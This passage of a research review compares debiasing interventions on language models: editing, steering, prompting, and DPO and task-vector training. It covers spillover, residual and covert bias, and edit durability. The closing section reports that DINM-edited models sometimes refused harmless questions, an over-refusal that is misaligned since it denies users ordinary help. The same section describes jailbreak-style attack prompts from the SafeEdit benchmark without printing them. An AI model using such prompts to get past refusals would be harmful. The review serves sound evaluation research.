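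### An audit of ten models

Chand, Baca and Ferrara used ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from seven families including Gemma, Llama and Mistral. They compared four techniques:

- Logit steering projects a bias direction out of the activations at the second-to-last layer.
- Activation patching, in their use of the term, does the same at each of the last five layers.
- Prompt debiasing puts an instruction before the text, for example to treat all genders equally.
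- BiasEdit changes weights in the second-to-last layer.

They applied each technique to each model four times, targeting gender, profession, race and religion in turn, for a total of 160 interventions. After each one they measured all four kinds of bias, for a total of 640 evaluations, 160 of the targeted bias and 480 of the others. The test items came from the part of StereoSet that uses pairs of sentences. For example, "My neighbor is Hispanic" can be followed by a stereotyped sentence (he doesn't speak English), an anti-stereotyped one (he went to college and teaches) or a meaningless one (about dogs' tails).

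The combined ICAT score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases (33 of 160) and worsened significantly for an untargeted bias in 31.5% (about 151 of 480). These percentages are not directly comparable, since one is for improvements and the other for declines. If the interventions had done nothing, a test at the usual 5% level would have shown a significant worsening in only 2% or 3% of cases, so most of these effects are real.

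A lower ICAT score also doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping, because the score falls when a model gets worse at language. The averages suggest that this happened often. Interventions aimed at profession lowered the ICAT score for profession by 3.16 points, and interventions aimed at race lowered the same score by 3.20. Since the two drops are nearly equal, the most likely cause is general damage to the models. Language-modelling scores fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more.

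On the stereotype score alone, BiasEdit did best, lowering the score for the targeted bias in 72.5% of its 40 runs, compared with 45% for prompts, 42.5% for activation patching and 35% for logit steering. A method that moved the score up or down at random would lower it about half the time. BiasEdit had by far the widest spread of results, and any fall counted as a success, even one that took the score well below 50. The three largest helpful spillovers came from BiasEdit, but in one of them the language-modelling score dropped by more than 20%.

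### How overlap between directions causes spillover

Chand and colleagues propose that the spillover occurs because a model's representations of gender, race, religion and profession overlap, so an edit to one disturbs the others. They suggest the overlap arises because Western texts about religion often also discuss gender roles, ethnic identity and particular jobs.

The geometry is the same as in DAMA's loss of factual gender. Suppose the gender direction is u = (1, 0) and the profession direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Projecting out u turns v into (0, 0.8), whose squared length is 0.64, so the edit removes 36% of v's squared length, which is the square of the cosine.

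This loss can help or harm, depending on how the model uses the profession direction. Suppose later layers associate positions further along v with gentleness, and the word "nurse" moves an activation 2 units along v. After the edit, "nurse" moves it only 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 units. The smaller shift helps if the model was relying on a stereotype about nurses, but does harm if the model needs the same signal to keep track of a person's job in the text.

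Spillover can also make a stereotype stronger. Suppose the text is about a male nurse, and the word "man" moves the activation 3 units backwards along u, and therefore 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 units backwards along v. The position along v is then 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the two associations nearly cancel. Projecting out gender removes the contribution of "man" but leaves 1.28 units from "nurse", so a stereotype about nurses that had little effect on this sentence now has a larger one.

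*Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) found an overlap this large in Llama 2 7B Chat. The cosine between the vectors for gender bias and racial bias was about 0.8, which would mean a loss of 64%. The vector for racial bias also brought out gender and religious bias. The overlap was smaller in the base model, possibly because chat training teaches a model to treat all biased statements as the same kind of thing. If so, the vectors may share a general signal for biased content rather than a link between race and gender.

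Overlap is therefore a plausible cause of spillover. Chand and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of bias, but they didn't report the angles between these directions or check whether closer pairs had more spillover. When Ong and colleagues ran a similar check for other behaviours, the cosine between directions was a poor guide to side effects. Some spillover has a simpler cause, which is that the prompt against gender bias also addresses professions directly. It includes the statement that an engineer could be any gender.

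### How much of the audit holds up

Religion showed both the largest helpful and the largest harmful spillovers. Its small sample seems to explain this better than Chand and colleagues' interpretation that religion is especially entangled with other subjects. The test had only 78 items on religion, compared with 242 on gender, 827 on professions and 976 on race. Suppose an edit made a model switch its choice on 20% of the items, with each switch equally likely to go either way. The stereotype score would typically move by about 5 points for religion, 3 for gender and 1.4 for race. Gender had the second-smallest sample and the second-largest spillovers, as we would expect from sample size alone. Chand and colleagues also mention sample size as a possible explanation.

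The two projection methods did poorly, but the directions were crude. The researchers computed them from short contrasts such as "He is" and "She is" or "Black person" and "White person", which may be of little use for a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour. They took the directions from the final layer but removed them at earlier layers, where the same concept may lie along a somewhat different direction. They also found each direction with principal component analysis, which normally begins by subtracting the average. They don't say whether they subtracted it, but doing so would have removed most of what the contrasts have in common, which is the direction they were looking for.

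BiasEdit's editors were trained on examples from the same StereoSet data as the test, which should have helped it with the targeted bias. But the audit also put it at a disadvantage by adapting it to pairs of sentences, when it was designed for single sentences. The audit also edited the same layer in every model, whereas BiasEdit's developers had chosen the best layers for each.

The audit shows that an intervention against one kind of bias can change others in either direction, at least on StereoSet and in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Anyone who edits a model should therefore test the groups they didn't target. BiasEdit's lead in lowering the targeted score is probably real. The audit doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that every debiasing intervention involves a trade-off, since some runs reduced stereotyping both on the target and elsewhere. The 31.5% figure may be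 too high for larger models if they keep more of their language ability.

### Training on one group also affects others

Spillover isn't peculiar to editing. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models against gender bias only and then tested them on the nine subjects in BBQ. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. For each pair it minimises

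L = −log σ(β[log(p_w / q_w) − log(p_r / q_r)])

Here p_w and p_r are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and q_w and q_r are the original model's. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. If training raises the preferred answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the rejected one from 0.6 to 0.3, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. DPO therefore trains the model to prefer one answer, whereas BiasEdit is meant to make two answers equally likely.

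The training data came from 3,847 gender questions. The table shows accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the right answer is always "unknown". The researchers did not use the gender questions in the table for training.

| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 88.6 → 99.4 | 69.6 → 89.4 | 99.4 → 100 |
| Race | 88.7 → 95.3 | 68.5 → 80.1 | 94.8 → 96.3 |
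| Disability | 76.9 → 79.1 | 50.8 → 46.8 | 91.1 → 95.4 |
| Sexual orientation | 92.4 → 92.3 | 73.4 → 67.8 | 96.3 → 94.2 |
| Physical appearance | 88.8 → 77.8 | 57.6 → 43.3 | 88.1 → 85.7 |

Training on gender helped with race and hurt with physical appearance in all three models. The overall averages don't show the harm because accuracy rose for every subject on the questions that the text does answer. In Llama, accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 88.2% for physical appearance.

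The measure can't show that the declines are worsening disparities, as Paraschou and colleagues describe them, because it counts any answer to an ambiguous question other than "unknown" as an error, whether the answer fits the stereotype or goes against it. Llama clearly became more likely to give a definite answer about people's appearance, which raised one score and lowered the other, but it may or may not have become more prejudiced. The researchers also trained and tested on the same kind of multiple-choice question, and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about bias from what they learned about the format. The paper contains a few errors, including a p-value above 1, but the declines in Llama and the figures for physical appearance agree with its overall totals.

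### Task vectors and preference training

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares editing with training more directly, using the same tests for eight debiasing methods. Four are prompts. The others are DPO, ordinary fine-tuning on anti-stereotyped answers, a form of safety training called Safe RLHF, and an editing method called a task vector. Xin Xu also led the work on BiasEdit, which is not one of the eight.

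To make the edit, the researchers first train a copy of the model to give biased answers. They then change the original model's weights by the same amount in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − (θ_biased − θ)

If the biased training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the edit lowers it to 0.47. The method changes weights throughout the model without first locating specific ones to edit, so it tests a broader idea of editing than ROME or BiasEdit does.

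Xu and colleagues trained on StereoSet and tested mainly on the ambiguous questions in BBQ. Their bias-free score is the percentage of responses that are anti-stereotyped or some form of "unknown". The table shows this score for four models, with the change in accuracy on BoolQ and COPA, a test in which the model chooses which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of another.

| Model | Bias-free score: original | DPO | Task vector | BoolQ: DPO | Task vector | COPA: DPO | Task vector |
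|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 58.6 | 82.8 | +0.3 | −22.6 | −1 | −34 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2 | 85.9 | 90.0 | −0.6 | −11.0 | 0 | −34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 43.4 | 64.6 | +0.3 | −14.5 | +1 | −13 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 53.9 | 60.8 | 93.9 | −0.6 | −11.7 | −2 | −15 |

The task vector raised the bias-free score more than DPO in all four models, but it also cut Llama's accuracy on COPA from 94% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. DPO barely reduced accuracy, but it raised the bias-free score much less.

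The task vector's gains come almost entirely from the models taking a side less often. In Llama, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 24.6% to 72.4%, while stereotyped answers fell from 47.6% to 17.2% and anti-stereotyped answers from 27.8% to 10.4%. When Llama did take a side, it chose the stereotype 63% of the time before the edit and 62% after it. The figures were the same for Mistral and Qwen, and 56% and 58% for DeepSeek. DPO hardly changed this share either. "Unknown" is the right response to these questions, so the edited models did improve, but when they took a side they favoured the stereotype about as often as before. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with steering.

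The task vector also doesn't beat DPO on every test. Xu and colleagues included two models trained to reason before answering. On BBQ, DPO did better than the task vector in one of these models, and both methods made the other model worse. In a second test, which used multi-turn conversations, the task vector beat DPO in only three of six models. In the reasoning version of Llama, the task vector lowered the score from 77.8 to 60.1.

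The researchers didn't test the two methods under equal conditions. They trained every weight to obtain the task vector but ran DPO with LoRA, which allows only a limited change to the weights. They also subtracted the whole vector, although a smaller multiple might have done less damage. Part of the difference in the methods' results may come from how much each changed the model.

BiasFreeBench compared prompts with training on six models, and prompts did better on average in all six. In the audit by Chand and colleagues, prompts lowered the stereotype score less than half the time. The results may differ because the audit used StereoSet, which forces a choice between two sentences, while BiasFreeBench lets a model decline to choose. Telling a model to avoid bias may make it decline more often without changing which of two sentences it gives a higher probability.

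DPO also produced some helpful spillover in *BiasFreeBench*. Training on only the gender items in StereoSet worked about as well across BBQ's nine subjects as training on all four of StereoSet's kinds of bias. Ordinary fine-tuning, in contrast, worked best with all four. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gender items may be higher quality or implicitly cover other biases. Another possibility is that the models learned something general, such as caution about questions that compare groups.

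### Editing and fine-tuning on the same models

Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, testing BiasEdit alongside several kinds of fine-tuning, steering and prompting on three models. They ranked eight methods on each of 15 measures of gender, race and religious bias and averaged the ranks, so an average of 1 is the best possible and 4.5 is the middle. The table also gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier set of ARC questions. The BiasEdit and PEFT accuracies are for the versions aimed at gender.

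| Method | Average rank: Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy: Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 68.1 | 96.4 | 76.1 |
| BiasEdit | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 37.7 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| PEFT (fine-tuning a few weights) | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 48.5 | 72.8 | 48.4 |
| ReGiFT (fine-tuning on written reasoning) | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 63.1 | 92.7 | 71.2 |
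| LFTF (locating a layer, then fine-tuning it) | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 68.6 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| FairSteer (activation steering) | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 69.0 | 96.4 | 77.5 |
| KnowBias | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 71.9 | 94.1 | 73.7 |

BiasEdit reduced bias slightly less than two of the three fine-tuning methods did, and it harmed the models' abilities far more than ReGiFT did. The loss of ability was comparable to PEFT's, larger in two models and smaller in the third. LFTF, the method closest to locate-then-edit, preserved the models' abilities but left many of the bias scores almost unchanged.

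BiasEdit also performed much worse here than in its developers' tests. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's ICAT score for gender on StereoSet's single-sentence items from 51.5 to 59.1, whereas the developers had reported a rise from 53 to 81 in the earlier Llama3-8B. They tested the edit on the same pairs they had given the editor, which may explain much of the difference, although the models and settings also differed.

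KnowBias is Pan and colleagues' own method, so its first-place ranking deserves more caution than the order of the other methods. It amplifies neurons that help a model recognise bias, which the researchers find with questions such as whether race influences problem-solving skills. In Llama-3.2-3B, amplifying neurons found with questions about race improved the ICAT score for gender from 70.0 to 85.5, slightly more than amplifying those found with questions about gender (84.0). Yan and colleagues' MEMIT edits transferred in a similar way, but those edits had wrecked the model. With KnowBias the model kept its abilities, so a shared mechanism for recognising bias is a more plausible explanation for the transfer.

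A debiasing edit can improve a model's bias score while making some of its answers worse. In one StereoSet item on race, the unedited model gave a probability of 84% to a man taking food to a homeless shelter and 11% to a man looking for a car to steal. KnowBias changed both to about 50%. This removed an imbalance that favoured the group, but it also made the criminal stereotype more than four times as likely.

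The rankings also have weaknesses. Each method used its own training data, and an average rank doesn't show how large the differences are. The scores for BBQ's unambiguous questions, which supply a fifth of the ranks, also look wrong. They range from −0.69 to −0.95 for the unedited models, but a model that answered those questions correctly would score about zero.

Neither comparison shows that editing changes a stereotype more precisely than training does. Most of the methods that left a model's abilities intact, whether edits or training, had little effect on bias. BiasEdit, PEFT and the task vector all seriously damaged those abilities. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues ran a decisive test, which would adjust the strength of each method until all of them reduced general ability by the same amount, then compare how much stereotyping remained for the targeted group and for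 the others.

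## What remains after a stereotype has been edited

An edit can succeed on its own measure and still leave part of the stereotype for other tests to detect, as DAMA did on WinoBias. The clearest example comes from word embeddings, an older and simpler technology that gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

### Stereotypes that survive in word embeddings

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the gender bias of a word as its projection onto the direction from "she" to "he". They set this projection to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, so "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but "queen" still was. Two years later, Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users can drop. Both methods greatly reduced bias by this definition without hurting the embeddings' performance on standard tests.

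Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the stereotypes were gone. They set aside words like "mother" and took the 500 words that leaned most towards each gender in the original embeddings. A clustering algorithm then sorted these 1,000 words into two groups using only their edited vectors. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and asked it to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on either test.

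| Test | Bolukbasi: before | After | Zhao: ordinary embeddings | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male-leaning neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The methods changed how words relate to "he" and "she" but hardly changed how they relate to one another. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first coordinate is the gender direction and that "nurse" is (−2, 3), "receptionist" is (−2, 4) and "engineer" is (2, −3). Setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 3), (0, 4) and (0, −3). None of the words now leans towards either gender, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer".

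Gonen and Goldberg argue that these remaining relations matter more than the link to "he" and "she". A program that screens résumés could learn from past decisions to prefer one cluster of words, and so favour men without using any explicitly gendered word. Gonen and Goldberg didn't build such a program. Their main tests also used the most biased words in the vocabulary, so the stereotypes may be harder to recover from less biased words.

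### Signals that an edit misses and signals that return

Removing a single direction is a weak form of erasure. LEACE, which guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the label, would have removed more. But even perfect linear erasure can leave information about the label that a nonlinear system can use.

Suppose the vectors for female-stereotyped jobs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for male-stereotyped jobs are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would remove nothing. Now suppose an MLP layer computes f(x + y) + f(−x − y), where x and y are a vector's coordinates and f replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 2 for both female-stereotyped jobs and 0 for both male-stereotyped ones, so the layer has completely recovered the stereotype.

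It's unclear how often language models store stereotypes in this form. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was nonlinear, but their result isn't an example of this, because the two debiasing methods had left plenty of linear information for the classifier to use.

Later layers of a language model can also respond to an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for a different prompt, and measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's original answer. Often one later attention layer contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When they disabled a layer in the middle of the network, the two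 responses together restored about 70% of the score that the answer would otherwise have lost.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads in several families of models, using general text instead of factual prompts. The repair was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding what was lost. They concluded that it was unlikely to have a single explanation, and attributed perhaps 30% of it to the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the whole vector. Removing one component tends to shorten the vector, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

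Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that the later components don't switch on in response to damage at all. On their account, these components always push against the signal, and removing the signal simply removes the push. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and varied the strength λ of the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most for the answer. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it is that of the opposite answer. The contribution of a later unit to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

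E(λ) = own + γλ

Here γ is a fixed coefficient, negative for a unit that opposes the signal, and "own" is what the unit contributes when the signal is absent. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5 (invented figures), the unit contributes −1 in the normal model and +0.5 without the signal. This change looks like a repair. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But they had selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units.

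None of these studies concerns stereotypes, but the mechanism would matter for a debiasing edit. Suppose two layers each add 4 units in favour of "she" after "nurse", and a later component subtracts half of whatever reaches it. The model's original preference is 8 − 4 = 4 units. An edit that removes the first layer's 4 units leaves a preference of 4 − 2 = 2. The later component explains why the preference falls by only 2 units rather than 4, but the 2 units that remain come from the unedited layer, so a stereotype can survive an edit only if the signal has another route through the model.

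### Stereotypes that models don't state openly

Most debiasing benchmarks name a group and test what the model associates with it. Three studies tested for stereotypes less directly, in models that appear unbiased when the question is explicit. Developers had changed these models by training, not by located edits, so the studies can't show how much of a stereotype remains after a located edit.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in Standardized American English, without mentioning race. They measured how likely the models were to describe each writer with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy", taken from studies, begun in 1933, of stereotypes held by Americans. One set of tweets contained 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when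 I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am". In a second set, the tweets in the two dialects also differed in content.

The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any that those studies had recorded for African Americans. When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives as their strongest associations. The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. With one text as the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used the standard dialect. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with the standard dialect.

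Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was, to see what that training does. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives linked to African Americans by name rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For adjectives linked to the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between open and covert stereotypes therefore widened because the open ones improved while the covert ones stayed about the same. The comparison covers only one pair of models and nine prompts, and the models may also differ in other ways.

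*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted a psychological test of word association. In one version, the model receives a shuffled list of school subjects and writes "boy" or "girl" after each. The score is the share of the girl's subjects that fit the stereotype plus the share of the boy's subjects that do, minus 1, so 0 means no bias and 1 means a perfect stereotype. In a typical response, GPT-4 gave the girl five humanities and two sciences and the boy the reverse, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

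GPT-4 had correctly answered 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions by saying that there was not enough information. Yet all eight models in the study, including GPT-4, linked science with boys, and the models' average score was significantly biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions, such as which of two candidates, one Black and one White, should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. These decisions were also biased, though less strongly. The tasks ask a model to sort words or people when it has almost nothing else to go on, so they reveal associations well but may exaggerate how much those associations affect decisions based on real evidence.

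*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training meant to align it with human values. When asked whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits, the original model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the aligned model 8.1%. When asked instead to match "black" and "white" with such words, the original model paired "black" with the negative ones in 64.1% of cases and the aligned model in 91.4%. Random matching would give 50%.

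Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model doesn't interpret "black" as a race in the matching task, so whatever restrains it on questions about race has no effect. They tested this in Llama 3 8B by copying its activations for "black" and "white" into a prompt that asks whether a word refers to race or colour. The aligned model's activations favoured "colour" almost exactly as much as activations from prompts clearly about colours, while the original model's activations favoured neither answer by much.

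This explanation also raises a doubt about the measure. If the aligned model takes "black" to be a colour, linking it with negative words may reflect the colour's associations in English more than beliefs about Black people. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the 70B model's score fell from above 50% to 38.5%. Sun and colleagues count any association that could plausibly be read as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging how the output affects readers, but poor for deciding what the model has learned about race.

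They then used LoRA to train the 8B model to treat "black" and "white" as racial terms in ambiguous sentences. The ideal value in the table's first column is 50, and lower is better in the others. "No clear answer" is the share of responses that failed to answer the question.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Matching task | Explicit questions | BBQ | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
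| Layers 1–20 trained | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Layers 21–32 trained | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that early layers are the better place to intervene. The BBQ scores and the unanswered questions support this, but the matching task hardly does, since 42.3 and 58.7 are almost equally far from 50. The early version also had more layers to train, 20 compared with 12. A separate experiment is better evidence because it changed ten layers at a time. Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a prompt about race reduced the bias most when done in early layers, and had little or no effect after layer 18.

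Making race more prominent need not contradict Karvonen and Marks, who made hiring decisions fairer by neutralising it, because the two tasks differ. Race affected the hiring models' decisions, so hiding it removed the cause of the bias. In the matching task, the words "black" and "white" stay in the prompt with all their other associations, and hiding their racial meaning removes only what would make the model respond cautiously.

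For located edits, these results mainly show that a good score on explicit questions isn't enough. Most of the scores for such edits come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which usually name the group. On a covert test, an edit might do better than training if it removed an association that both explicit and covert questions use, but it might do no better if dialect affects the model's judgement by a different route. Karvonen and Marks found that directions computed from explicit signals of race also worked when the only clue was an alumni network, which gives some reason for hope.

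Few researchers seem to have checked what remains after a stereotype has been edited. DAMA, FAST and BiasEdit were tested on short sentences, multiple-choice questions and translation. Xu and colleagues attribute BiasEdit's performance to the fact that it edits the parameters associated with bias, while methods such as INLP only adjust the model's output. A dialect test would be a good check on that claim. Published tests of located weight edits on dialect, long answers, hiring or tasks for AI agents are hard to find, and there may be none. The closest are the hiring study, which changed activations, and *BiasFreeBench*, which used conversations to test a task vector applied to the whole model.

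### Whether edits last and whether they can be undone

Companies often train a model further after changing it, to add a skill or adapt it to a customer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) tested what this does to factual edits in GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama 2 by training the edited models on common-sense reasoning data unrelated to the edited facts. Further training generally weakened the edits, and how much depended on the model, the editing method and the kind of training. It also removed a larger proportion of the edits when there were more of them.

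In one exception, training all the weights of GPT2-XL after 1,000 MEMIT edits raised the success rate by 3.37 percentage points, so some edits that had failed began to work. AlphaEdit's edits were vulnerable to later training, possibly because of how the method protects existing knowledge. It confines its changes to a space where they don't affect the output for keys the model already uses, and training can overwrite that space with little effect on the model's other knowledge.

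These results concern only facts. A debiasing edit could fare worse, because further training may teach the stereotype again. Ordinary training text often describes nurses as women, but it rarely mentions that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Guo and colleagues' relearning tests suggest that where in the model the edit is made would also matter.

An editor may also want to reverse an edit that turns out to be a mistake. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) used ROME to make a model give a false answer, then used it again to write the true answer back. GPT-2 XL then preferred the true answer in 99.9% of cases for the edited prompt and 96.1% for paraphrases. Accuracy on neighbouring facts rose from 75.6% after the first edit to 78.4% after the second, close to the 78.1% that Meng and colleagues had measured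 in the unedited model.

The side effects were usually tiny, with a median change in perplexity of less than a hundredth of a percent. But ROME ruined GPT-2 XL in 0.4% of cases, and the second edit could add to the damage. In GPT-J, the largest increase in perplexity was about 1,200-fold after the first edit and over a million-fold after the second. MEMIT caused no such collapses. The study covers only one edit at a time, and again only edits to facts.

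Anyone who kept a copy of the original weights or of the change can undo the edit without making a second one. ROME adds a known matrix to a weight matrix W, so subtracting that matrix restores W apart from rounding. Removing FAST's stamp undoes its edit. DAMA replaces W with PW, and many matrices W give the same PW, so nobody can recover the original from the edited weights alone. That makes the edit harder to reverse deliberately, but further training can still rebuild the association.

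### Three explanations of the residue

Part of a stereotype can remain after an edit for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. The edit may have changed the wrong site in the model, leaving the association intact elsewhere. Several sites may carry the stereotype, so that changing one leaves the others. Or the score used to measure the edit may have covered only part of the stereotype, so that the edit removed everything the score could detect but left the rest.

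Researchers could separate these by repeating an edit with one thing changed at a time and scoring each version on tests that weren't used to make it, such as a dialect test.

| Explanation | Change that should remove the residue |
|---|---|
| Wrong site | The same edit at a different single site |
| Distributed mechanism | The same edit at many sites together, when no single site is enough |
| Measure too narrow | An edit at the original site, made with a wider range of prompts |

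The edits would need to reduce the model's general ability by the same amount at every site and use the same fixed method, such as a projection. Given Wang and Veitch's experiment with random heads, an optimised edit that succeeded at a new site would not show that the first site was wrong.

Researchers can run two further checks. The first is to hold the later, unedited layers at the values they had before the edit. If the edit then works much better, those layers were compensating for it. The second is to disable the edited component in the original model. If this changes the result of one test of the stereotype but not another, the two tests depend on different parts of the model, so success on the first is not good evidence about the second.

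Word embeddings are the simplest case. They have no layers, so the remaining bias can't come from editing the wrong one. The debiasing methods almost completely removed the projection they targeted, but Gonen and Goldberg still found bias because that projection was too narrow a measure of it.

The bias that remained after DAMA's edits probably has two causes. In LLaMA 7B, DAMA left a gap on WinoBias, which suggests that its measure of bias was narrow, since it used only prompts that lead from a profession to a pronoun. Adding prompts that lead from a pronoun to a profession would test this explanation. In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA erased nearly all of the stereotype signal from the layers it edited but left about half of the stereotype coefficient, even though that was its own measure. The remaining bias most likely reached the output through the attention layers and the unedited MLP layers, which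 could be tested by extending the projection to them.

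## Edits aimed at toxicity, personality and ethical conduct

Researchers have also edited models to make them refuse harmful requests, show a different personality or make different moral judgements. These edits show whether the findings from debiasing also hold for dispositions that matter more directly for safety than most stereotypes do.

### Editing a model to refuse harmful requests

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, SafeEdit, and an editing method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring). SafeEdit combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, which are texts added to a question to get a model to answer it. Each item also includes an unsafe answer and a safe one, which is a refusal with an explanation.

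ROME needs a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, but a harmful request can run to several sentences and have no clear subject. DINM compares whole answers instead, and needs only one example for an edit:

1. The researchers run the model on the safe answer and on the unsafe one, and record the vectors after every layer.
2. They choose the layer where the two vectors are furthest apart and call it the toxic layer.
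3. They train the second MLP matrix of that layer, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, for a few steps. The loss is c·L_e + L_c, where L_e = −log P(safe answer | request), L_c penalises changes to the model's response to an ordinary question, and c sets the balance between them.
4. They add an instruction to the end of every request, telling the model to give the right answer if the request is reasonable.

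Wang and colleagues tested each edited model on five kinds of input: the one used for the edit, the same question without an attack, the same question with a new attack, a new question with the same attack, and a new question with a new attack. A classifier judged whether the responses were safe. The table gives the percentage of safe responses for each model, including versions of DINM with one part missing.

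| Version | LLaMA-2 7B Chat: average of five tests | New question, new attack | Mistral 7B: average of five tests | New question, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.7 | 21.2 | 46.1 | 48.7 |
| Added instruction only | 64.8 | 55.3 | 71.6 | 74.8 |
| Edit only | 81.7 | 52.2 | 80.3 | 60.6 |
| Edit and instruction (DINM) | 88.6 | 77.5 | 96.6 | 93.6 |
| The same with a random layer | 80.3 | 60.1 | 67.9 | 62.1 |

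DINM generalised far better than the debiasing edits that failed on rewordings, but much of its improvement came from the instruction, so the figures for the full method overstate the effect of changing the weights. The instruction alone produced about half of DINM's improvement in the average. On new questions with new attacks, the instruction alone worked better than the edit alone.

The choice of layer made a large difference. In Mistral, editing a random layer produced fewer safe responses than adding the instruction alone. This is some of the best evidence for locating a disposition before editing it, but it is consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that always editing the same good layer works as well as choosing one by tracing. Vectors in a transformer usually get longer in later layers. If they are three times as long at layer 30 as at layer 10, the same angle between two vectors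 gives three times the distance, so DINM's rule may tend to pick late layers whatever answers it compares. Comparing it with always editing one late layer would show whether the rule adds anything.

The edit also had side effects. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 55.2% to 53.4% in LLaMA-2 and from 51.2% to 47.5% in Mistral. The edited models sometimes refused to answer harmless questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, and their output tended to be repetitive.

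In a separate comparison, DINM did better than two training methods. On new questions with new attacks, Mistral gave safe responses 94.5% of the time after DINM, 91.9% after DPO (training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers) and 82.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on knowledge questions was 42.9% after DINM, but only 6.1% after DPO and 10.3% after fine-tuning. The last two figures are so low that the training may have been set up badly, especially since DPO hardly reduced the models' abilities in *BiasFreeBench*.

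### Safe scores from broken models

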